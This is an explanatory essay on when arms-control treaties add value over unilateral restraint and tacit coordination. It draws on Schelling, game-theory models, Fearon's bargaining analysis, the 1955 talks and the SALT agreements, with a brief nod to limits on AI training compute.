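# When formal arms-control treaties add value over unilateral restraint and tacit coordination

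## What are treaties, unilateral restraint and tacit coordination?

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over the number and kinds of weapons they build, where they put them and how they use them. Most people associate it with treaties, especially the long US–Soviet negotiations of the Cold War. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in the textbook *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, observe that the public came to expect a formal treaty, inspections and enforcement, but that arms control does not always need them. States have also limited weapons by deciding alone not to build them, or by holding back for as long as a rival visibly did the same. Specialists disagree about how much a signed text adds to what these other methods can achieve, and whether the addition justifies years of negotiation. The same questions now arise over proposals that governments limit the largest computations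 used to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

### The routes to restraint

In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared three strategies open to a state that wants less competition with a rival: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. They drew their examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. Their division is a good starting point, though negotiation can produce two rather different things.

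A treaty, or formal agreement, is a written, negotiated commitment that binds states under international law, usually after ratification. Ratification is a signatory state's final consent to be bound. The US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

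Negotiators can also reach an informal agreement, which is an explicit understanding, spoken or written, that is not legally binding. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states agreed, among other things, to notify one another of large military manoeuvres, but they deliberately did not make the document a treaty.

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to forgo or cut a weapon or activity without a promise from its rival. George Quester's chapter in Ramberg's *Arms Control Without Negotiation* treats Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and Germany as cases of such restraint over nuclear weapons. Sometimes a state publicly announces a step and invites its rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the two steps are called reciprocal unilateral measures. The best-known example is the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, in which Washington and Moscow each announced cuts, mainly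 in short-range nuclear weapons, without negotiating a treaty.

The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a similar move in 1985, and the article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* quotes his plan in detail. The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothballing half its strategic bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks. The arrangement would become permanent if Moscow did so. Otherwise, the United States could presumably dig out its silos again.

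Tacit coordination is mutual restraint without an explicit agreement. Rivals reach it through actions and signals, with each side basing its conduct on the other's. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* gives the example of a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same. The article classes this as bargaining rather than coercion because both sides must choose the result. It also notes that states rarely rely on purely tacit or purely formal dealings, so many real cases fall between the categories.

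Not everyone would call all of this arms control. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* gives the term's conventional meaning among scholars and practitioners as a cooperative relationship with reciprocity and mutually agreed restraints. By that definition, a country that never builds a bomb has not engaged in arms control. The disagreement is partly about words, and it matters here only because a treaty has to be compared with everything the rivals might have done instead, whether or not it counts as arms control.

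### Why rivals arm, and what arms control is for

Two states may arm against each other even when both would prefer a less intense rivalry. The usual explanation is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe, but states often have no equivalent measure.

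Jervis's main illustration is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade were at Britain's mercy. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British navy was also an instrument of coercion, whether or not Britain meant it to be.

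If rivalry worked only this way, restraint would nearly always be in both sides' interest, and the difficulty would be arranging it. Jervis's later article *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* describes a second path to war. Threats and insecurity may have brought on war in 1914, but the war of 1939 followed British conciliation of Germany. Reassuring a state bent on expansion can do harm. How much any form of restraint can achieve therefore depends on the kind of rival a government faces, which it often does not know at the time.

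*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, contains the classic statement of what arms control is for. Schelling and Halperin held that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the damage if war comes anyway, and reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition. Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, quotes their statement in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009).

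The founders of the field treated reductions as a means that might or might not serve these ends, not as an end in itself. Larsen and Wirtz point out that, on this view, rivals could sensibly agree to increase some kinds of weapons. Schelling gave one reason for caution about deep cuts. When both sides have few weapons, a small amount of cheating gives a large advantage, so an arms race that starts from a low level might be more violent.

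*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three goals that people have had for arms control. The first is stability, which is roughly what Schelling and Halperin wanted. The second is disarmament, which means shrinking arsenals and the interests that depend on them. The third is advantage. Those who seek it want terms that constrain the rival more than themselves, as when the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own between the world wars. The article argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. People can therefore agree on every fact about a treaty and still disagree about whether it worked.

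### Schelling's case for unsigned restraint

The founders of arms-control theory did not assume that restraint required a treaty. The clearest evidence is *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay that *Daedalus* published in autumn 1960 and reprinted in 2005. When Schelling wrote it, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons, although their delegates in Geneva had not agreed on a test ban. He wrote that the moratorium had come about without detailed negotiations, careful specifications or documents to initial and ratify, but he still called it "a genuine instance" of arms control.

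Schelling thought that any arms-control agreement holds mainly because each side expects the other to abstain only as long as it does so itself. He thought this expectation was probably already at work in the moratorium. Each government was giving up improvements to its weapons, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. Schelling admitted that the arrangement was tentative and conditional, but he thought a signed agreement might be just as conditional. He also admitted that without inspection rights the United States could not be sure the Soviet Union was complying, particularly over the tests that were easiest to disguise. The moratorium ended in 1961, the year after the essay appeared.

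Schelling found many other restraints of the same sort. Patrolling bombers seemed to follow "traffic rules", staying on their own side of certain lines that each government made known simply by observing them. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. The Soviets had recently "negotiated" a clearer understanding about sharing the Pacific for target practice, through what he called a process of nudging. But he noticed that these understandings mostly concerned what the two countries did with their weapons and only rarely what they possessed. That is a serious limitation, since most of the famous treaties are about the size and make-up of arsenals.

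He also argued that an unwritten limit has to be simple, and preferably all-or-none, so that each side can recognise it from the other's behaviour. Both governments can see what it means to stop nuclear testing altogether. If each instead chose its own permitted yields, altitudes and locations, they would be unlikely to choose the same limits, or different ones that both regarded as equivalent. But a limit chosen for its simplicity may favour one side.

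Motives also matter more without a treaty. Negotiators can agree on clear terms while unsure of each other's purposes, because the text records what each side has undertaken. When there is no text, the rival has to work out the intention behind the behaviour. Schelling imagined the United States shifting towards missile-carrying submarines on the understanding that the Soviet Union would make a similar shift. These submarines are hard to destroy, so their owner is under little pressure to fire first. Soviet planners might see only a new weapons programme and not realise that it depended on a similar Soviet shift.

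Schelling thought a treaty might be the wrong tool for the complicated matter he cared about most, the stability of nuclear forces. He expected that negotiating a detailed definition of a "stable" force would be extraordinarily difficult, perhaps impossible, and that the two sides might do better to move in that direction separately while watching each other. He was tentative about all this. He called it an unanswered question whether the Soviets would take part beyond what they already did, and he doubted that the American bureaucracy and Congress could keep up a consistent message. According to Krepon's *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the 1961 book took the same broad view, counting unilateral initiatives and tacit arrangements as arms control along with negotiated ones.

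### Weapons, monitoring and computation

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A launcher is the equipment that fires the missile carrying it, such as an underground silo or a tube on a submarine. A country can have far more warheads than launchers because multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. For example, ten silos, each holding a missile with three warheads, count as ten launchers and thirty warheads. A limit on launchers therefore doesn't necessarily limit warheads, which mattered in the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

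Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. States do much of this by national technical means, their own satellites and sensors, which monitor a rival without entering its territory. On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors to the site. In his essay, Schelling imagines two countries that each feel safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. They could settle at modest levels if each knew what the other had, while ignorance might drive both to build without limit. But the evidence that would reassure one side might also help it target the other's missiles.

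A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. A developer runs large numbers of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal values to fit its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies.

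### When a treaty adds value

It is tempting to credit a treaty with all the restraint that follows its signature. But the rivals might have held back anyway, for reasons of cost or through the sort of mutual watching that Schelling described. A treaty adds value only if the outcome is better than the rivals would have reached without it, after counting the costs of negotiating:

value added = outcome with the treaty − outcome without it − cost of negotiating

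"Outcome" here means how well the rivals achieve the 1961 aims of reducing the risk of war, the damage if it comes and the expense of preparing for it. Negotiating a treaty takes diplomats' time, and it can also lead a government to concede something it needed or to keep an unwanted weapon in order to trade it away. By 1985 Schelling himself had become a critic of the negotiations.

Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding volumes, proposed a similar standard, which Krepon also quotes. He held that arms control should reduce the hazards of present armament policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce. But Brennan compared arms control with present policy, whereas the test above compares a treaty with the best the rivals would have managed by other means, which is usually harder to improve on. Larsen and Wirtz in effect claim that treaties can do better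 than those other means, since they hold that negotiation lets states be secure with fewer weapons than each would choose alone. Nobody can test this claim directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without the negotiation.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and more than a hundred countries joined it. Scoville (1977), a critical assessment of the arms-control record, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and tested at a higher rate than before. Scoville concludes that the treaty was at best an environmental agreement. Neither the rise in testing nor the number of members is enough to judge that conclusion, which depends on what the two countries would have done without the treaty. They might have tested even more, and in the open air.

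## Why would rivals who both want restraint need a treaty?

What Washington and Moscow would have done without the 1963 test ban depends largely on what each wanted. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to set out the possibilities. If two states each decide whether to hold back or to arm, there are four possible outcomes. How each state ranks them largely determines whether a treaty could help.

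Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, leaving Britain poorer but otherwise no worse off. The memorandum's author favoured building. Jervis points out that the author never considered that neither country might build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

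### Four ways to rank the outcomes

The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one state, where higher is better. In each game, the rival ranks the outcomes the same way from its own side.

| Game | Both hold back | It arms, rival holds back | Both arm | It holds back, rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
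| Deadlock | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In deadlock, each state would rather have an arms race than mutual restraint. No treaty can help such rivals, since there is nothing they would both gain from it. A state that holds back alone gets its worst outcome, and signals of goodwill make no difference. The governments may still negotiate, perhaps to please their allies or voters, but they have no reason to reach an agreement.

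The prisoner's dilemma also gives each state a reason to arm whatever its rival does. Arming gets it 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms too. So both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Signing a promise doesn't change this, because a state that signs and then arms still gets 5 if its rival holds back. Unconditional restraint does badly too, since the rival has no reason to return it. But rivals usually face the same choice year after year, and each can hold back only as long as the other does. Such restraint can last, with or without a treaty, if both states care enough about the future and notice cheating soon enough.

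The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. When arms control resembles a stag hunt, each state's first choice is mutual restraint. Jervis explains that a hunter may still leave to chase a rabbit because he fears that another hunter has misunderstood the plan, will chase a passing rabbit, or distrusts a third member of the group. If he voices this fear, the others have more reason to doubt him.

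With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If being caught disarmed is a disaster worth −10 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 85 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about minor upheavals on the Continent because it had time to respond if one turned out serious, while Austria could not be so relaxed because it had strong neighbours on several sides.

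A state with that sort of margin can move first in a stag hunt. If its rival sees the step and believes it, the rival's best reply is to hold back too, so they don't need to negotiate. Where doubts are stronger, talk alone may help. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* models states that do not know how inclined their opponents are to arm. A "normal" state arms only if it is almost sure that the other will, and a "fairly tough" one prefers to do whatever the other does. There is also a small chance that the opponent is "very tough" and will arm regardless. That chance can be enough to start a race, because each state fears that the other is very tough or will arm out of the same fear.

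No outside power enforces what these states tell each other, so they can send any message without penalty. Their messages can still be informative because the states want different things from the exchange. The fairly tough state puts the highest value on learning what its opponent will do, while the other two mainly want to make the opponent less likely to arm. Negotiations may therefore prevent some arms races even if nobody can enforce the result, but only between rivals who would mostly prefer to avoid one.

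In a game of chicken, an arms race is the worst outcome for both states. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would arm, so each tries to convince the other that it will arm regardless. Unilateral restraint avoids the worst outcome but gives the rival the outcome it most wants. Negotiation can offer an even split, although each state still has a reason to threaten to let the talks collapse.

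In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, George Downs and David Rocke say that an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock all meet that condition. Downs and colleagues leave out chicken because they consider it too unstable to describe two states that keep arming year after year. The two states may also have different rankings, so that one faces a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in deadlock. An observer can't tell which of these situations they are in just by seeing both build weapons, and a treaty can help only if both would gain from mutual restraint.

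### What rivals do not know about each other

States must choose without being sure what their rivals prefer, or even what they are doing. Downs and colleagues consider how unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation cope with four sources of uncertainty: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

A government may misrepresent its forces or its aims. Even a state that prefers an arms race to mutual restraint has good reason to claim it wants restraint if it hopes its rival will hold back first. Intelligence can also be poor. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged that belief. An observer who sees a weapon clearly may still misjudge its purpose, as Schelling feared Soviet planners would with American submarines.

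Problems of control arise when a government's own forces or officials do not do what it wants. In a well-known story, President Kennedy discovered during the Cuban missile crisis that American missiles he had wanted out of Turkey were still there. Downs and colleagues cite the story but also mention research that challenges it.

Uncertainty most obviously affects unilateral action by making it hard for a rival to interpret. A cut in numbers may look like a way to save money or a trick, while giving up a means of attack is easier to interpret. Downs and colleagues quote Palmerston, the British foreign minister, on the London Conference that settled Belgian neutrality. He wrote that the line of Belgian fortresses would no longer serve as points of attack on France at the frontier nearest its capital. He thought France ought to take this as unequivocal proof of the other powers' peaceful intentions.

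But a peaceful step can lead a rival to build more weapons even if the rival understands it. Suppose a state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. Any given military result now costs the rival more, which is a reason to buy less, but it also takes more weapons to achieve. Downs and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how sensitive the rival's demand is to price. If a 10 per cent price rise reduces demand for military effect by 10 per cent, the number of weapons stays the same. If demand falls by only 5 per cent, the rival builds more weapons, and if it falls by 15 per cent, the rival builds fewer. A government considering such a step is unlikely to know which case it faces.

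Tacit bargaining is difficult for a related reason, which is that a state must infer its rival's strategy from a few noisy moves. Downs and Rocke studied this with a computer simulation. Each state has a best rate of arming that does not depend on what its rival does, and both have been arming at their best rates for some time. One state then makes a cooperative gesture by arming more slowly. Its rival may return the gesture in full, ignore it or answer with a smaller one, which the article calls cautious reciprocity.

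Suppose both states have been adding 100 missiles a year, and state A cuts its next increase to 60. The following year, a fully reciprocal rival would add 60, a cautious one 80 and an unresponsive one 100. If A's intelligence is accurate only to within 20 missiles or so, an observed increase of 80 is consistent with all three. Downs and Rocke assign probabilities to the rival's possible strategies and ask which of seven strategies would do best for A under each combination of probabilities. Their model also assumes a bias in how states perceive each other. They write that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. The model's results therefore depend heavily on the size of this bias, which is hard to measure.

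Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is particularly vulnerable to such errors. A state using it holds back in the first round and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Two such states can keep up mutual restraint indefinitely, each earning 3 per round. Suppose that in round four state A mistakes B's launch of a weather satellite for a missile test. In round five A arms in retaliation, while B still holds back because A did so in round four. In round six B retaliates, while A copies B's restraint from round five. They continue to arm in alternate rounds, each convinced that it is only responding, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

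A second mistake can bring them back to mutual restraint or leave both arming. If errors are equally likely in either direction, two tit-for-tat players will, over the long run, spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the errors are, for an average payoff of (3 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4, or 2.25. If the only errors are restraint mistaken for arming, roughly the kind a suspicious government would make, both eventually arm and never stop. A state can prevent this by overlooking an occasional apparent breach, but a rival who knows it does this can cheat occasionally.

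### How early detection makes restraint last

Even if states never misread each other, they may notice cheating late. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a cheat goes unnoticed for L rounds, after which cooperation ends for good and both states arm. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. A government that is impatient or doubts the relationship will last has a lower d.

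A state that keeps its word gets 3 in every round. A cheat gets 5 for L rounds and then 1 in every round after that. Adding up the two streams of payoffs, with each future round discounted by d, shows that keeping faith is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

d must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices cheating after one round, 0.84 if it takes four rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. A government with d = 0.8 would keep its word if it expected discovery within three rounds, but not if it expected discovery to take four. A larger gain from cheating also raises the threshold. If cheating yielded 9 instead of 5, perhaps because it allowed a breakout that the rival could not soon match, the right-hand side would rise to 0.75, and with a lag of four rounds d would have to be at least 0.93.

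Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition in a continuous-time model, where restraint is also easier to enforce when the future matters more, detection is faster, cheating brings smaller gains or the breakdown of cooperation does more harm. He argues that the 1963 test ban appealed partly because it was self-enforcing, since each side could easily tell if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere and could then resume its own tests. The two governments had spent six years negotiating over a ban on all tests, and the talks had stalled mainly over how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow and how inspectors would conduct them.

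Shortening the lag, L, is one of the clearest benefits a treaty can offer. Rivals can do this by agreeing to exchange data, admit inspectors or leave each other's satellites alone. Restraint may then survive between governments that would otherwise be too impatient or too suspicious to maintain it. But a treaty does not shorten the lag where a state can already observe everything that matters with its own satellites, or where the rival refuses the necessary inspections because it fears espionage.

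### Definitions, terms and disputes

A shorter lag is of little use if the two sides disagree about whether what they detected is a violation. If both have stopped building bombers without signing anything, and one then fits missiles to a transport aircraft, it may honestly believe that it has kept to the understanding while its rival honestly disagrees. Fearon notes that unforeseen developments often make it unclear what counts as going back on an agreement. Negotiators can reduce the problem by defining a violation in advance, but they cannot remove it, because engineers will sometimes develop something the definition does not cover. A precise definition also makes clear to each side exactly what it may still build.

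Negotiators can also choose among bargains. Rivals who would both gain from restraint can usually share the gain in many ways, and they rarely want the same one. Schelling argued that limits without a signed agreement need to be simple and preferably all-or-none. A treaty can set unequal ceilings, exchange a concession on one weapon for a concession on another, or phase in cuts over several years. Rivals need some way to compare their forces before they can make such trades. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) contrasts the US–Soviet nuclear competition, which had a long record of restraint, with a nineteenth-century Anglo-French naval race that had no arms diplomacy. One explanation the article considers is whether the rivals used force equivalence to compare their strength.

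The terms of an agreement affect whether it will last. In the example above, both states got 3 from mutual restraint. If they instead sign an uneven deal worth 4 to one and 2 to the other, the disadvantaged state has more to gain by cheating and will comply only if d^L is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. Fearon's model likewise shows that when two states would lose equally from a breakdown, an even agreement is easier to enforce. A state that would lose more from a breakdown will accept worse terms.

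A channel for disputes helps with the misread signal in the tit-for-tat example. If A asks about the launch before retaliating, and B can show that it was a weather satellite, they avoid the cycle of retaliation. B has to provide evidence, since a cheat would also claim to have launched a weather satellite, and that evidence may reveal things B would rather keep secret. Still, asking a question is much less burdensome than a round of arming, and a standing committee makes asking routine rather than an accusation.

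Most of this does not depend on a ratified treaty. An informal agreement can define terms and set up a committee, and governments can agree to exchange data without legislative ratification. The theory so far gives reasons to negotiate explicitly, but whether legal form adds anything is a separate question.

Rivals who sign a treaty still need tacit bargaining because, as Schelling saw, a treaty also depends on each side expecting the other to respond in kind. The publisher's description of Downs and Rocke's 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* presents tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties. A signed text makes each side's responses easier to judge.

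### Why a long future can delay agreement

Many theorists of cooperation in the 1980s held that rivals who expected to deal with each other for a long time would find restraint easier. Political scientists call this expectation the shadow of the future. Fearon accepts that it makes agreements easier to enforce, but argues that the theory leaves out how states settle on an agreement in the first place. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms.

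He models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either deal than none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and both are worse off until they agree. When one gives way, they adopt the deal the other wanted and move on to the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In Fearon's numerical example, a state values its preferred deal at 1 a year, its rival's preferred deal at 0 and no agreement at −5. If both governments discount the future at 10 per cent a year, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time in the slowest of the model's possible solutions. The expected delay in that solution is one year, and it grows as the discount rate falls.

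To see what happens to enforcement with the same payoffs, suppose also that a state gains 5 a year from cheating for as long as nobody notices. The state with the worse deal will then keep its word if it values payoffs at the end of the detection lag at least half as much as present ones.

| Annual discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the deal holds | Expected delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
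| 10% | 6.9 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 13.9 years | 2 years |
| 2% | 34.7 years | 5 years |

The lags are very long because a breakdown does so much damage in this example, and they are not estimates for real treaties. The important result is that both columns grow together. More patient governments can tolerate slower detection, but they also take longer to agree. Because they value the future nearly as much as the present, they gain a lot over the years from a better deal and lose little by waiting another day to concede.

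Governments usually expect an arms-control treaty to bind them for the foreseeable future. This makes restraint more durable, but it may also make the terms harder to settle. Short or renewable agreements may be quicker to conclude, although the parties must negotiate again sooner and have less protection in the meantime. Tacit restraint avoids formal bargaining, but only because the rivals accept whatever simple limit they happen to recognise.

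Fearon notes that the result depends on there being only two possible deals. If negotiators can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, the standard models predict immediate agreement. If each side is unsure how much the other would accept, long delays can return, because each may hold out to show that it can tolerate waiting. Theory does not predict which pattern will occur in a given negotiation. Fearon also lists more ordinary causes of delay, such as technical complexity and the time a government needs to build support at home. He draws broad comparisons with border disputes and civil wars but does not test the argument systematically, since nobody has a good measure of how heavily leaders discount the future.

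He also warns that the historical record can make enforcement look less important than it is. Governments that expect any agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so the talks that historians study tend to be those where both sides thought they could solve the problem of cheating. The visible quarrels in those talks will be about terms rather than enforcement.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

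The talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s allow a partial test of these ideas. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation proposed reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. According to Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, the two sides were by then close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty, but they never concluded one.

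Evangelista uses the case to examine two accounts of how rivals come to cooperate. One is tit-for-tat, in which states respond to each other's conduct in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other is GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction), which the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed. A government using GRIT announces and carries out a series of small conciliatory steps, hoping to wear down the other side's mistrust. Both accounts assume that the rivals would like to cooperate if they could find a way.

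The American documents suggested otherwise. Evangelista worked from records of National Security Council meetings, a report to the president by his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, and memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. He concludes that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, and that most American officials preferred the risk of an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. In the terms of the table above, the United States was in deadlock.

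If Evangelista is right, better verification or more patient signalling would not have saved the talks. American officials doubted that they could monitor Soviet compliance, but he finds that they would have favoured a build-up anyway. He also criticises tit-for-tat for treating each state as a single decision-maker, because the pressure to arm came partly from inside the American government and a Soviet concession would not necessarily have reduced it. He sees a similar weakness in GRIT, which places the obstacle in the minds of individual leaders. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, had cautioned more generally that anyone who sees conflict should consider whether the parties have any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it.

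Fearon interprets the same events as a war of attrition. He accepts that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, rejected the terms available in 1955, but thinks they saw the arms race as costly and expected to get better terms by waiting. In a memorandum that June, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output" and described America's greater military potential as bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon also notes that Dulles backed Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection largely to deflect public and allied pressure for arms control.

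Evangelista and Fearon also disagree about the military's role. Evangelista holds that the Joint Chiefs did not regard arming as costly and could block concessions that Eisenhower might have made. Fearon replies that the Joint Chiefs have no formal power to veto a president's initiatives, though he concedes that their testimony to Congress can sometimes amount to a veto.

The two readings are hard to tell apart on the evidence from 1955 alone, because an official who wanted no agreement and one who was holding out for a better one would both have rejected the Soviet proposal. Dulles's remark about not giving up bargaining power for too little slightly favours Fearon's reading, since it implies that he would have given it up for enough in return. But he was one official among several, and the Defense Department's opposition looks more like deadlock. Soviet intentions are even less certain.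 Evangelista could read internal American papers written at the time, but for the Soviet side he had to rely heavily on memoirs and published sources, including Khrushchev's tape-recorded reminiscences.

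## What did the SALT agreements change?

Serious American–Soviet talks on long-range nuclear forces began in November 1969, after failed exchanges in 1955. President Lyndon Johnson had proposed limiting missile defences in the mid-1960s. The historian John Maurer writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race but feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone, and that a bilateral agreement would give him political cover for restraint he already favoured. Moscow refused at first and agreed to talk only as Johnson was leaving office, so Richard Nixon inherited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

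Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves for five years. A second round of talks led to the SALT II treaty, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 but the United States never ratified.

### The 1972 agreements

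The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, according to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). The treaty prohibited a nationwide defence, or a base for one, and any anti-missile system at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. It had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each, and the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow while the United States kept that of its missile field.

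Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement as "essentially a holding action", meant to limit competition in missiles while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement. It froze each side's missile launchers at the number in service or under construction. Either side could add submarine launchers, up to a second ceiling, only by retiring older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
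|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers if older launchers are retired | 710 | 950 |

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives these ceilings, except that it lists 1,056 American ICBM launchers, while the United States later declared 1,054. The ceilings allowed the Soviet Union 648 more missile launchers than the United States, and Senator Henry Jackson accused Nixon of giving away too much. But the agreement did not limit warheads or bombers, and the United States had several times as many bombers as the Soviet Union.

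### Why the negotiators counted launchers

Missile silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to photograph, but warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and the surest way to count them is on-site inspection. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in a 2021 paper for the CSBA, a Washington defence institute, that the Soviets objected to such inspections, and that relying instead on national technical means, such as satellites, made the agreements of the 1970s possible. Negotiators therefore set limits on things each side could already see, such as silos and submarines.

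They could do this only by leaving a large gap. Its size can be estimated from the forces both governments declared when they signed SALT II, which the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces. In June 1979 the United States had 550 ICBM launchers with MIRVs, whose missiles carried no more than three warheads each according to the treaty, and 496 submarine launchers with MIRVs, whose missiles usually carried about ten. For Soviet missiles, the treaty gives only the largest number of warheads each type had carried in tests, which was between four and ten. The Soviet figure for 1979 below assumes that each missile carried at least the smallest of these maximums for its class.

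| | Missile launchers | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|
| United States before MIRVs | 1,710 | about 1,700 |
| United States, June 1979 | 1,710 | about 7,300 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 ceilings | 2,358 | about 2,400 |
| Soviet Union, June 1979 | 2,348 | at least 5,000 |

The launcher totals barely changed, while American missile warheads roughly quadrupled and Soviet ones at least doubled. These estimates exclude the weapons on bombers. Cameron reports that the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 MIRVs when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. Judging by the 1979 figures, the real number was about twice that. Soviet warhead numbers kept growing into the 1980s, and Reagan wrote to Congress in June 1986 that Soviet strategic warheads and bombs had quadrupled since 1972.

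### Did SALT cause the spread of MIRVs?

In his letter, Reagan claimed that SALT had "codified" this build-up. For the United States, the dates rule out some critics' stronger claim that SALT caused it by making launchers scarce, so that each side had to put more warheads on the ones it had. According to the treaty's own notes, the Poseidon, the submarine missile that carried most American MIRVs, first flew in 1968, the year before the talks began. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before Nixon signed the first SALT agreements, while it was still free to build as many launchers as Congress would pay for.

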